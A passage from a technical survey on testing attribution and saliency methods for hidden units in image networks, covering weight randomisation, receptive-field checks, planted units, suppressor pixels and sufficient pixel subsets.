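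In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extend the image-recovery result to several of these methods, assuming only that a random filter is equally likely to point in any direction. They interpret the maps more favourably, as showing the input information that the network uses in its decision rather than a score for each pixel. Even if that is right, a map that stays the same for every unit can't show which information a particular unit used.

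### Randomising the weights

A related test changes the network instead of the unit. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and checked whether the explanation changed. In the cascading version, they started at the output and randomised one layer or block after another until no trained weights remained. In the independent version, they randomised a single layer and left the others intact.

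On Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, randomising layers changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. The guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. Some of the maps also looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on the similarity measure. The bird's outline remained visible after several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. For example, if a three-pixel map changes from (3, −2, 1) to (−3, 2, −1), its absolute values stay the same, although every pixel now has the opposite effect. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with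 image and text classification*, attribute much of the resemblance to multiplying by the input, which copies the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are.

For a hidden unit, randomisation has to start at the unit's own layer. The layers above do not affect its activation, so changing them should not affect an explanation from a method that starts at the unit. Randomising the unit's incoming weights creates a new unit that uses the same lower-layer features, so this version of the test is very similar to a unit swap. The new unit must be active on the image, or there is no activation to explain.

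Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"*, ran both versions on VGG-16. They optimised masks for photographs of a junco (a small bird), corn and an Irish terrier. In the cascading version, randomising the final fully connected layers did not make the masks look random. They began to look random only when randomisation reached the fourth or fifth group of convolutional layers.

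Fong and colleagues offer a good explanation of why this result need not be a failure. They optimised each mask for whichever output neuron was most active. When only the top layers were random, that neuron computed a random combination of convolutional features that still described the object. A mask over the bird could therefore correctly explain the partly randomised network. Three photographs judged by eye are too little evidence to establish whether the masks were right, but they show why a test can't simply require the explanation to change as much as possible.

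### What else can decide the result

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, develop this objection. They first show that SSIM rewards noise. One of its factors is

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB measures how the two maps vary together, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returns fresh noise each time, σ_AB is about 0 and the factor is close to 0. The test then counts this as an excellent result, although the maps contain no information about the network. Some of the gradient's success may come from this, because gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise.

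Their second objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves the strongest activations below it unchanged. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are three times as strong, and both groups feed into a unit with new random weights. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution equals or exceeds it only about 10% of the time. A good explanation should therefore often highlight the same areas after randomisation.

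The network's structure can also limit how much the explanation changes. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer, the explanations' overall appearance stayed strongly correlated with the original. The class scores did too, so a method that produced a completely different map would have been wrong.

They also found that guided backpropagation, which does badly in tests that randomise the weights, clearly outperformed the gradient in a removal test that blurred the highest-ranked patches. They treat this as a reason to distrust rankings based on randomisation. But both results can be true, because if guided backpropagation outlines the foreground object, blurring that object will lower many outputs, including the one being explained. A removal test on one output can't show whether the map would have been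 the same for another.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) argue that a saliency method can also fail a sanity check because of the images chosen. If a picture contains only one object, in the centre, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so similar maps for the two networks can both be correct. They therefore built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name only the object from one group of classes. In their examples, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant object for the fine-tuned network, but both objects for a random one.

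This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but not that it can distinguish two units in the same network. Training changes the weights and therefore the ReLU masks, so the recorded information r also changes. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment, r stayed the same and only the neuron changed. A direct test would use one network with an output for each object and explain each output in turn on the same picture.

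Researchers still use weight randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer, reports low similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation, and presents this as support for its highlighted regions. Binder and colleagues accept the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether changing the weights has any effect on the explanation. They reject the idea that the method whose maps change most must be the best.

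### Testing which unit a region drives

Comparing explanations of different units can't show on its own whether they are correct. Two units can respond to the same part of an image, so their explanations should be similar. A method can also give very different explanations for different units and still be wrong. For example, a program could pick a random region using the unit's channel number as the seed. It would give each unit a different explanation and repeat it every time, without depending on what the unit responds to.

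It is therefore better to test the regions on both units than to compare only the pictures. Call the toy face unit A, and add a unit B that depends mainly on the nose:

A = max(0, 8·max(e1, e2) + 4n − 6w − 2)

B = max(0, 2·max(e1, e2) + 9n − 1)

On a face with both eyes, a nose and no caption, both units output 10. Keeping different parts gives these recoveries:

| Part kept | Recovery of A | Recovery of B | A minus B |
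|---|---|---|---|
| First eye | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nose | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| First eye and nose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A method that returned the eye and nose together for both units would get perfect keep scores without finding any difference between the units. If it instead returned the first eye for A and the nose for B, each region would favour the unit it was meant to explain.

To turn this into one score, write R_A and R_B for the two explanations, with equal areas, and r_A(R) for the recovery of unit A when only region R is visible:

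selectivity = [r_A(R_A) − r_B(R_A)] + [r_B(R_B) − r_A(R_B)]

For the eye and the nose, the score is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If the method returns the same region twice, the score is 0. Both brackets are necessary because some units recover more easily than others. Suppose A recovers 0.9 from any region and B recovers 0.3. The first bracket alone would be 0.6, which looks like selectivity, but the second would be −0.6, so the score is 0.

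A score near 0 may mean that the method missed a difference between the units, or that the units depend on the same parts of this image. To find out which, a researcher can measure both units on many control regions chosen without the method. If some regions clearly drive A more than B, others clearly drive B more than A, and these differences remain with new fills, there was a difference for the method to detect. If no region separates the units, the researcher should choose another pair, preferably two units whose activations are only weakly correlated across a large set of images.

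The score should also come from several fills, because a mask border might activate A but not B, which would look like selectivity. An explanation can score high and still be incomplete. The first eye separates A from B very well, but someone who saw only that highlight would not learn that the nose also contributes to A.

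## Can a method be tested on a unit whose answer is known?

We could tell whether a score was right for the toy units A and B because we knew both formulas. Nobody has such a formula for a trained unit deep in a network. But we do know that pixels outside a convolutional unit's theoretical receptive field cannot affect it, and researchers can test explanations against this fact. They can also build images or whole networks for which more of the answer is known.

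### Marks outside the receptive field

To use the field as a test, a researcher has to know where it lies as well as how wide it is. This means tracing its edges back to the image one layer at a time. If a layer has filters of width k, a stride of s and p pixels of padding (a blank border around its input), then output positions a to b depend on input positions

a·s − p to b·s − p + k − 1

Le and Borji work through a network for estimating body poses that begins with a 9×9 convolution, a 2×2 pooling step with a stride of 2, and another 9×9 convolution. Take position 20 on a row of the third layer's map, counting from 0, and assume no padding:

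| Layer, working backwards | Filter width | Stride | Input positions | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, convolution | 9 | 1 | 20 to 28 | 9 |
| Second, pooling | 2 | 2 | 40 to 57 | 18 |
| First, convolution | 9 | 1 | 40 to 65 | 26 |

The unit depends only on pixel columns 40 to 65, and the same calculation gives its rows. A highlight that includes column 70 is wrong, even if it looks sensible. The unit's receptive field covers about 1.3% of a 224×224 image, so a method that ignored the unit's position would almost certainly fail the test.

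The test applies to a unit at one position, because a channel's mean depends on every position and a distant pixel can change which position holds the maximum. A researcher explaining a channel's maximum should therefore first fix the position where it occurs.

Some methods, such as the gradient, pass automatically. The gradient is exactly zero outside the receptive field, so passing doesn't show whether it is a good explanation inside the field. A method that highlights whole segments can fail because a segment may cross the field's edge. The empirical field is usually smaller than the theoretical one, so a highlight can lie inside the theoretical field and still be wrong.

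Some networks also contain operations that widen the field to the whole image. A squeeze-and-excitation block, for example, averages each channel over its entire map and uses the averages to compute a multiplier for every channel. After such a block, any pixel can affect any position, and the calculation above gives a field that is far too small. Normalisation layers that compute their averages from the current image have the same effect. To check the calculated field, one can replace all the pixels outside it with noise. If the activation changes by more than rounding error, the network contains a global operation or the calculation is wrong.

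### Disconnecting part of a grid

When a unit's receptive field covers the whole image, a researcher can restrict it artificially. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) did this for class outputs in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They started from an existing test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2×2 grid, applies an attribution method to the output for one class, and measures the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's photograph. Attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25.

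A low score in this test is ambiguous. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the network may use both dogs as evidence for one breed, and an explanation that marks both would be correct. Rao and colleagues removed the ambiguity by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own classifier. Pixels in the other three photographs then cannot affect that classifier's output, so any attribution to them is an error. The test also needs no fill, because it cuts connections instead of changing pixels.

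The test used VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 attributions per method and only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Two opposite corners of each grid showed the same class, but only one was connected to the output. Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, which discards information about where the channel mattered. If a channel outputs 10 on each of two dogs, and the gradient is 1 throughout the connected cell and 0 in the other three, the weight is 0.25 and both dogs get a score of 2.5.

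All methods that pass a signal backwards scored almost perfectly, because no signal can travel along a missing connection. Guided backpropagation was one of them, so a method that fails a unit swap can still pass this test. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't judge the marks inside the connected cell.

An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), adds layer-wise relevance propagation, which also did well. But the paper notes that someone could rewrite the network, without changing what it computes, so that relevance reached the disconnected cells. For instance, they could replace a missing connection with two parallel connections with weights of 1 and −1, which cancel out, but a rule that passes back only positive contributions would send relevance along the connection with weight 1.

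For a hidden unit with a limited receptive field, the same test does not require modifying the network. A researcher can paste one copy of an object inside the field and another outside it. A method is wrong if it highlights the copy outside the field, which cannot affect the unit.

### Images with controlled parts

To judge marks inside the field, a researcher needs to know which content matters, and one way to know is to generate the images. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known, and FunnyBirds uses computer-drawn birds with parts that a researcher can remove without leaving a hole. With both, the researcher trains a network on the images and compares its explanations with the objects or parts that define the right answer.

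The weakness is that the network may not use the parts of the image it was meant to use, as *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) points out. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a network was trained on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, even from the edge objects alone, but from the central objects alone it got only one right. An explanation that highlighted both objects would have matched the design but misdescribed the network. This example shows that the problem can occur, but because it used only two training images, it doesn't show how often.

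Khakzar and colleagues therefore generated the content from the network itself. They began with an image of random noise and optimised one patch, u, to activate a class output f. They optimised a second patch, n, to activate a different class while leaving f unchanged. The penalty for changing f was

[f(u and n) − f(u)]² + [f(n) − f(noise alone)]²

If both terms are zero, n has no effect on f whether or not u is present. A good explanation of f should then give n no importance. These are some of the average scores over 1,000 generated images, where lower is better:

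| Method | Score for the irrelevant patch |
|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.835 |
| DeepSHAP (estimates Shapley values in a backward pass) | 1.03 |

Khakzar and colleagues describe the score as the importance given to n relative to the total. DeepSHAP's score of 1.03 is too high to be an ordinary share, so the order of the methods is safer to use than their exact scores.

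The patch is irrelevant only as a whole, and only against a background of noise. One half might raise f by exactly as much as the other half lowers it, in which case marking individual pixels would be correct. The optimisation also may not bring the penalty all the way to zero, so a tester should report how much effect remains.

In another experiment, Khakzar and colleagues generated two patches that each produced the full response alone, like the toy face's two eyes. They wanted methods to credit both equally. Extremal perturbation did badly, with a correlation of −0.68 between the importance it gave to the two patches. But it is designed to find the smallest sufficient region, which should contain only one patch, so it scored badly for doing what it was designed to do.

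All these scores are for class outputs. The procedure should also work for a hidden unit if the researcher replaces f with that unit's activation and optimises n to activate a neighbouring channel instead of another class.

### Planting a unit

A researcher who sets the weights by hand knows the whole computation. Zhang and colleagues built a 17-layer convolutional network that identifies the most common of several target colours in an image. Its first stage has one hidden channel per colour, and each channel responds to a single exact colour. It relies on a small circuit that recognises a whole number N:

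greater than i: G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equal to N: E_N(x) = ReLU(G_(N−1)(x) − G_N(x))

For whole numbers, E_N is 1 if x = N and 0 otherwise. A detector for the orange with red, green and blue values of (255, 127, 0) is then

C = ReLU(E_255(red) + E_127(green) + E_0(blue) − 2)

An exact match gives 3 − 2 = 1, and one wrong value gives 2 − 2 = 0. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour.

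Zhang and colleagues scored explanations of the class outputs, but the colour channels would also make good planted hidden units. They would also expose a problem with the gradient. C peaks sharply when the colour matches, so changing green from 127 to 126 or 128 switches the channel off. Standard software treats the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero as 0, so the gradient for green comes out as 1, which wrongly implies that more green would raise the response.

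Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct answers, they could isolate the effect of a method's settings. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels found, and set a pass mark of 0.5. Integrated gradients passed when its reference image had the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when the reference image was black, although the two colours look almost the same.

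They also used the network to test the tests. In one version, extra channels switch on for any colour that is neither a target nor the background, and they feed random signals into the counting layers. This imitates the way a trained network can react to an unfamiliar fill. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by their insertion and deletion scores and computed each ranking's correlation with the one based on the known answers:

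| Network | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Reacts to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 |

When the unit reacted to unfamiliar colours, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one. This is the missingness bias again, measured here against a known answer. Even without that reaction, the two rankings agreed only modestly, probably in part because insertion depends only on the order of the pixels, whereas F1 also depends on how much attribution each pixel receives.

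Training is an alternative to setting weights by hand, and it gives a more natural unit. A researcher can keep the lower layers of an existing network fixed and train one new channel to follow a written rule, as follows:

1. Write the rule in terms of parts that the researcher can add or remove, such as eyes, a nose and a caption.
2. Make training images in which these parts vary independently, so that no part can stand in for another.
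3. Train the new channel to output the number that the rule gives.
4. On new images, try every combination of parts and compare the channel's output with the rule. Also vary things that should not matter, such as position within the field, background and colour.
5. Score explanations only if the channel follows the rule closely, and report the remaining error.

The toy face has two eyes, a nose and a caption, so step 4 takes 16 images per background, one for each combination of parts. Removing one part at a time from a full face would take far fewer images, but it would miss the redundancy between the eyes. Even the full set doesn't show whether a channel trained to respond to eyes uses the whole eye or only the dark disc in the middle, so the researcher should also vary the parts of the eye before treating the whole eye as the right answer.

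### Pixels that cancel noise

Even when we know a unit's formula, the correct subset may be open to dispute. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a two-feature example that works equally well with two pixels. Let z be the signal that a unit should detect, equal to 1 or −1, and let η be noise, such as a change in lighting. Pixel 1 contains both, and pixel 2 contains only the noise:

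x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

The unit f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. Pixel 2 has a weight of −1 although, by itself, it carries no information about z. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, because it improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another variable.

Suppose z = 1, measure brightness as the difference from average, and fill hidden pixels with 0:

| η | x₁ | x₂ | Both visible | Only pixel 1 | Only pixel 2 |
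|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The first and third rows show that the unit needs pixel 2 to keep its output steady. Someone who looked only at the averages would miss this, because pixel 1 alone gives 1 on average and pixel 2 alone gives 0, so pixel 1 would seem sufficient and pixel 2 irrelevant.

Wilming and colleagues define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. By this definition, pixel 2 is not important, and highlighting it is a mistake. They prove that the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and several other methods all assign importance to the suppressor when the noise is normally distributed. A removal test also assigns it importance. In one illustrative example, the best weights are 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor, so ranking features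 by the size of their weights would put the suppressor first.

Methods that also use the statistics of the data can avoid this. One replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the output. In the two-pixel example, this gives 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2 if η is independent of z. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies a similar conversion to local linear approximations of non-linear models, and reports fewer false positives than other methods on a synthetic benchmark. A false positive is again a feature that has no association with the target.

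Whether pixel 2 belongs in the subset depends on what the highlight is meant to show. If it is meant to show which pixels determined the activation, both belong, because changing pixel 2 alone changes f. If it is meant to show which pixels contain what the unit detects, only pixel 1 belongs. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that such cases call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature, because the output is statistically independent of the suppressor, here pixel 2. Turning up a lamp in the scene raises both pixels by the same amount and leaves f unchanged, whereas editing pixel 2 alone breaks the natural link between them and so changes f.

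For a hidden unit, keep and removal tests can check only the first claim. An auditor could still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct highlight. If the highlight includes a patch of sky, the unit may respond to sky or may use the sky to correct for the weather, and switching the unit off makes sense only if it responds to sky. The weights do not show which is true. The same weights of 1 and −1 would combine two pieces of evidence if the two pixels varied independently and both carried information about the target. To find out, a researcher can vary the lighting of the whole scene as well as editing the patch alone, and check whether the patch's brightness is associated with the unit's activation across ordinary images.

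### From constructed units to natural ones

Zhang and colleagues use their network only to reject methods. A single failure is enough to disprove the claim that a method works for every convolutional network, but a method that passes on this network could still fail on others. They acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. In their main design, every pixel of a target colour has equal weight, which is unlikely in a natural unit.

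They also ran the methods on VGG-16 and found similar behaviour in sample pictures. In both networks, for example, DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. But nobody knows which pixels VGG-16 used, so we can't tell from the pictures whether those signs were wrong.

A method's failure is most likely to recur in a trained network if its cause is also present there. Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions in any network, so it can always highlight an irrelevant second dog. The gradient fails on the colour detector because that detector has a peak exactly at a whole number, which a trained unit may not have.

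Natural units may also respond to several unrelated things, and one feature may be spread over several units. A researcher can plant this too. Let e be 1 if an image contains an eye and v be 1 if it contains a wheel, and let two units compute

g = max(0, 0.8e + 0.6v)

h = max(0, 0.8v − 0.6e)

On an image with both an eye and a wheel, g is 1.4 and h is 0.2. Removing the eye lowers g to 0.6 but raises h to 0.8. A method that highlights only the strongest part would mark the eye for g and miss the wheel, even if it had passed every test on units with a single feature. Neither unit responds to the eye alone, but the weighted sum 0.8g − 0.6h equals e, which is 1 on the original image. Since a weighted sum of neurons also counts as a unit, a researcher can explain that sum instead.

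The researcher knows the answer here only because they chose the features and the weights. In a trained network, nobody knows how many features a unit mixes, and a method that works on a unit mixing two may fail on one mixing twenty. A useful test is therefore to plant units with one, two, five and twenty features in the same trained network and see how many features it takes for each method to fail. If a method fails at two, there is little reason to trust its highlight on a natural unit that seems to respond to both faces and cars.

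## Is a sufficient part the one the unit actually used?

A region can pass a keep test even if the unit did not depend on it in the original image. For example, the toy face unit, f = max(0, 8·max(e1, e2) + 4n − 6w − 2), gives f = 10 on a face with a nose, one eye in full view (e1 = 1) and the other slightly shaded (e2 = 0.9). The shaded eye contributes nothing to this value, because the formula uses only the larger eye value. Yet keeping only the shaded eye and the nose gives 7.2 + 4 − 2 = 9.2, a recovery of 0.92. The keep test correctly shows that the shaded eye can help activate the unit, but that eye did not do so in the original image.

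### Several parts can be sufficient

When both eyes are fully visible, either eye together with the nose gives the full 10, so neither pair is a better explanation than the other. The minimal sufficient subsets also change with the threshold τ:

| Threshold τ | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 2 | First eye; second eye; nose |
| Above 2, up to 6 | First eye; second eye |
| Above 6, up to 10 | First eye with nose; second eye with nose |

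As the threshold rises, the nose drops out of the answer and then comes back, although the unit is the same throughout.

Image classifiers have the same ambiguity. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divides 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7×7 grids and looks for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. A 7×7 grid has about 560 trillion subsets, so the paper uses a beam search, which extends a limited number of promising candidates one patch at a time. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient subset covering no more than 20% of the pixels. About 30% had more than one, counting subsets as different only if they shared at most one patch.

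The true share may be higher. The search in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) uses a heatmap to decide which patches to combine, so it can miss subsets that the heatmap ranks low. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same kind of search to irregular segments and collects as many subsets per image as it can find.

When several subsets are sufficient, the one a search returns may be arbitrary. In their 2020 study, Carter and colleagues checked this for the ResNet20 classifier whose remaining pixels had clustered along the bottom border. They added random noise with a variance of 10⁻¹² to its outputs, enough to break ties but far too little to affect anything else. Over 1,000 images, the remaining pixels then clustered nearer the centre.

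### What a list of subsets adds

Carter and colleagues showed in 2018 that a list of non-overlapping subsets can distinguish cases where any one of several patterns is enough from cases where all of them are required. If a function takes the maximum of several pattern detectors, and each pattern is strong enough alone, their algorithm lists every pattern separately. If the function takes the minimum, all the patterns must be present, so the algorithm returns one subset that contains them all.

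Masking every subset on the list is also guaranteed to bring the output below τ, unless the list covers the whole input. Carter and colleagues conclude that the values responsible for the output must lie somewhere in the list. This is true only in a weak sense. At τ = 8, the list for the toy face contains only one of the two equal eyes. Masking the listed parts brings the unit below 8, but the omitted eye is just as responsible as the listed one. Allowing subsets to overlap would solve this, but there could then be too many subsets to search or read.

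Each extra subset requires another search. For a 32×32 image, the first search takes about 525,000 runs of the network. Later searches start from an image that already has holes in it, so any distortion from the fill may grow. If the fill alone activates the unit above τ, the algorithm returns nothing.

### Pixels that people cannot recognise

The 2020 study tested whether sufficient subsets contain anything that people would consider evidence. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier is confident about a region with no recognisable sign of the class. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, and ran backward selection on the test images that each network classified with at least 99% confidence. On average, the networks kept that confidence with only 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or about 22 to 26 of 1,024,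 when the rest were set to the average colour.

The researchers then kept a fixed 5% of every test image, about 51 pixels. The networks classified these subsets about as accurately as the full photographs, and with slightly higher confidence. On random subsets of the same size, the networks did no better than chance.

For ImageNet, they used the faster gradient-based version of the search on Inception v3. On average, 9.1% of the pixels were enough to keep at least 90% confidence, ranging from 1.1% for the class "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". Many of these pixels were near the borders of the images. In a picture of a pizza, they were mainly on the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

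Four volunteers tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 images from the selected pixels. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and Carter and colleagues cite roughly 94% accuracy for people on the full images.

This comparison favours the networks, because the search chose the pixels to suit them. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. The volunteers saw a different sample of images, so we can't compare this directly with their 19.2%. Still, it suggests that the subsets are specific to one network as well as unrecognisable to people.

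### Do the pixels carry real signal?

To find out whether the subsets reflected real patterns in the data, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
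| Full images | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals that occur in both training and test photographs. However, the new networks could also have learned from the positions of the pixels the search had kept. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks from gradient-based explanations of CIFAR-10 images, without pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy.

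One of Carter and colleagues' results suggests such a leak. A ResNet20 trained on subsets selected by a ResNet18 scored 94.9%, while a ResNet20 trained on full images scored only 92.5%. A subset can't contain more information about the class than the full image, so the selection probably passed on the answer of the more accurate ResNet18. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a similar problem, where features selected for the true class predict it better than the full input does. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class, which keeps the true label out of the selection, but the pixels can still reveal the prediction.

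The ImageNet results are weaker evidence that the network used the selected pixels. Inception v3 scored 71.4% when trained and tested on the selected 10% of pixels, but it also scored 64.5% on a random 10%. When Carter and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any of the network's five best guesses was right, the random pixels scored higher, at 85.4% against 83.7%. Sparse pixels evidently carry a lot of signal however they are chosen, so successful retraining doesn't show that the original network used the selected ones.

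Another result connects the subsets more closely to the original networks' behaviour. Images that a network misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than images it classified correctly, even though the network was less confident about them. Lower confidence would normally make a subset larger, since fewer pixels can be removed before the output falls below the threshold. Small subsets may therefore indicate decisions based on weak evidence.

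Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient subsets larger and raised accuracy (from 95.2% to 96.1% for ResNet18). Carter and colleagues take this to mean that averaging reduces overinterpretation, because people classified larger subsets better. But a larger subset isn't necessarily more meaningful. If five networks each need a different set of scattered pixels, their average may need pixels from several of those sets. The volunteers saw only subsets from single networks, so the study doesn't show that people would recognise the ensemble's subsets more easily.

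### Repeating the study on hidden units

All these results concern class outputs. A hidden unit could behave quite differently, partly because a class probability depends on how far the winning score is ahead of the others. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the right class a score of 20 and every other class 5. On a subset of the pixels, the right class scores 8 and the others 0. The probability is e⁸/(e⁸ + 9) = 0.997, so the subset passes at 99%. But if the fill alone gives the right class a score of 0, the score's recovery is only 0.4. A hidden unit's activation doesn't depend on a lead over other classes, so keeping 90% of it may take many more pixels.

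A repeat would need units from several layers and images that strongly activate each one. For each unit, the researcher would fix the position where it is most active and find subsets at several levels of recovery. They would then compare these subsets with random ones of equal size inside the receptive field, and with shifted copies of the selected ones. The researcher would also need several fills, since Carter and colleagues' main results all come from one.

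The search would have to remove patches of pixels. A unit in AlexNet's fifth layer has a receptive field 195 pixels wide, so removing single pixels would take about 720 million runs. Removing patches 11 pixels wide would take about 53,000, and each run could stop at the unit's layer.

Volunteers could not name a class for most hidden units, but they could look at photographs that activate a unit and then judge which of two masked pictures activates it more. Retraining would not work because it would replace the unit. Averaging over networks would not work either, because a hidden unit usually has no exact counterpart in another network.

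### Three ways to reach the same activation

Suppose such a study finds scattered, meaningless-looking pixels that keep a hidden unit at its full activation. The unit may use those pixels in the photograph. Alternatively, the masked image may activate the unit through channels that the photograph did not use, or the search may have found pixels that work only with a particular fill.

A made-up unit shows how the channels can change without any sign of it in the unit's activation. Suppose the unit adds the outputs of two channels in the layer below. One responds to fur. The other responds to isolated dots, but surrounding texture suppresses it. Now keep a few scattered pixels from a photograph of a dog:

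| | Full photograph | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fur channel | 10 | 0 |
| Dot channel | 0 | 10 |
| Unit | 10 | 10 |

Recovery is 1, but the unit responded to fur in the photograph and to dots in the masked image. The visible pixels in the masked image all come from the photograph, but they had this effect only after the pixels around them were removed.

If the dots stand out only against grey, the activation will drop when the researcher changes the fill. But if the activation stays high with every fill, the unit may still be responding to dots, so the researcher also has to look at the layers below.

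In the layer directly below, this is simple, because each channel's contribution to the unit is just its activations multiplied by the unit's weights. Let c_i be the positive contribution of channel i on the full image and c′_i its positive contribution on the masked image. The share of the original contributions that survives in the same channels is

shared = Σ_i min(c_i, c′_i) / Σ_i c_i

This is 0 in the example above. If the fur channel had contributed 8 and the dot channel 1, recovery would be 0.9 and the shared part 0.8, so only a small part of the response would have come through a new channel.

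The researcher can then test the dot channel's effect by running the masked image again with that channel held at 0, its value on the full photograph. The unit falls from 10 to 0, which shows that its response to the masked image depended on a channel it did not use for the photograph. If the fur channel had stayed active, the researcher would still need to examine earlier layers, because the masked image might be activating the fur channel in an unusual way.

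### Evidence that units have more than one route

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show that a unit can have entirely separate routes for different kinds of image. In Inception-V1, a convolutional network, they built a unit that copied a feather detector when the input was a photograph and a doughnut detector when it was a picture synthesised to activate the unit strongly. A small classifier told the two kinds of input apart with 99.5% accuracy and switched off the wrong route. The unit's synthesised picture showed a doughnut, although the unit did not respond to doughnuts in photographs. When they replaced every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A classifier that detected flat grey patches could switch routes for masked images in the same way.

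Ordinary networks don't contain a deliberate switch, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They compared the activations in every layer for synthesised pictures of a class and photographs of that class, using rank correlation. Calling this similarity s, they rescaled it as

scaled similarity = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

where s_same is the average similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_different is the average between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the scaled similarity was close to 0. In those layers, a synthesised cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed aeroplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that even there it does not prove that the images took the same path.

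Unfamiliarity alone did not seem to explain this. Geirhos and colleagues compared photographs of the same class from a collection whose classes do not occur in ImageNet. In all but the last few layers, two such photographs still produced much more similar activity than a synthesised picture and a photograph did.

This experiment used synthesised pictures and class units, so it doesn't measure how often masked images activate hidden units by unusual routes. It does show that when two images both strongly activate a unit, that is weak evidence that they do so by the same route. Masked photographs keep some original pixels, which should make them more similar to the originals in places, but they also contain large areas that no photograph would contain.

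### Comparing circuits

Most activations in a lower layer may have little to do with the unit being explained, so correlating all of them can hide a difference that matters. One solution is to find the connections that the unit depends on. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, look for a small set of connections that preserves a channel's response. Each connection is the grid of weights that links one channel to a channel in the next layer. They score it by its output a at each position and the gradient of the explained response f:

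score = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|

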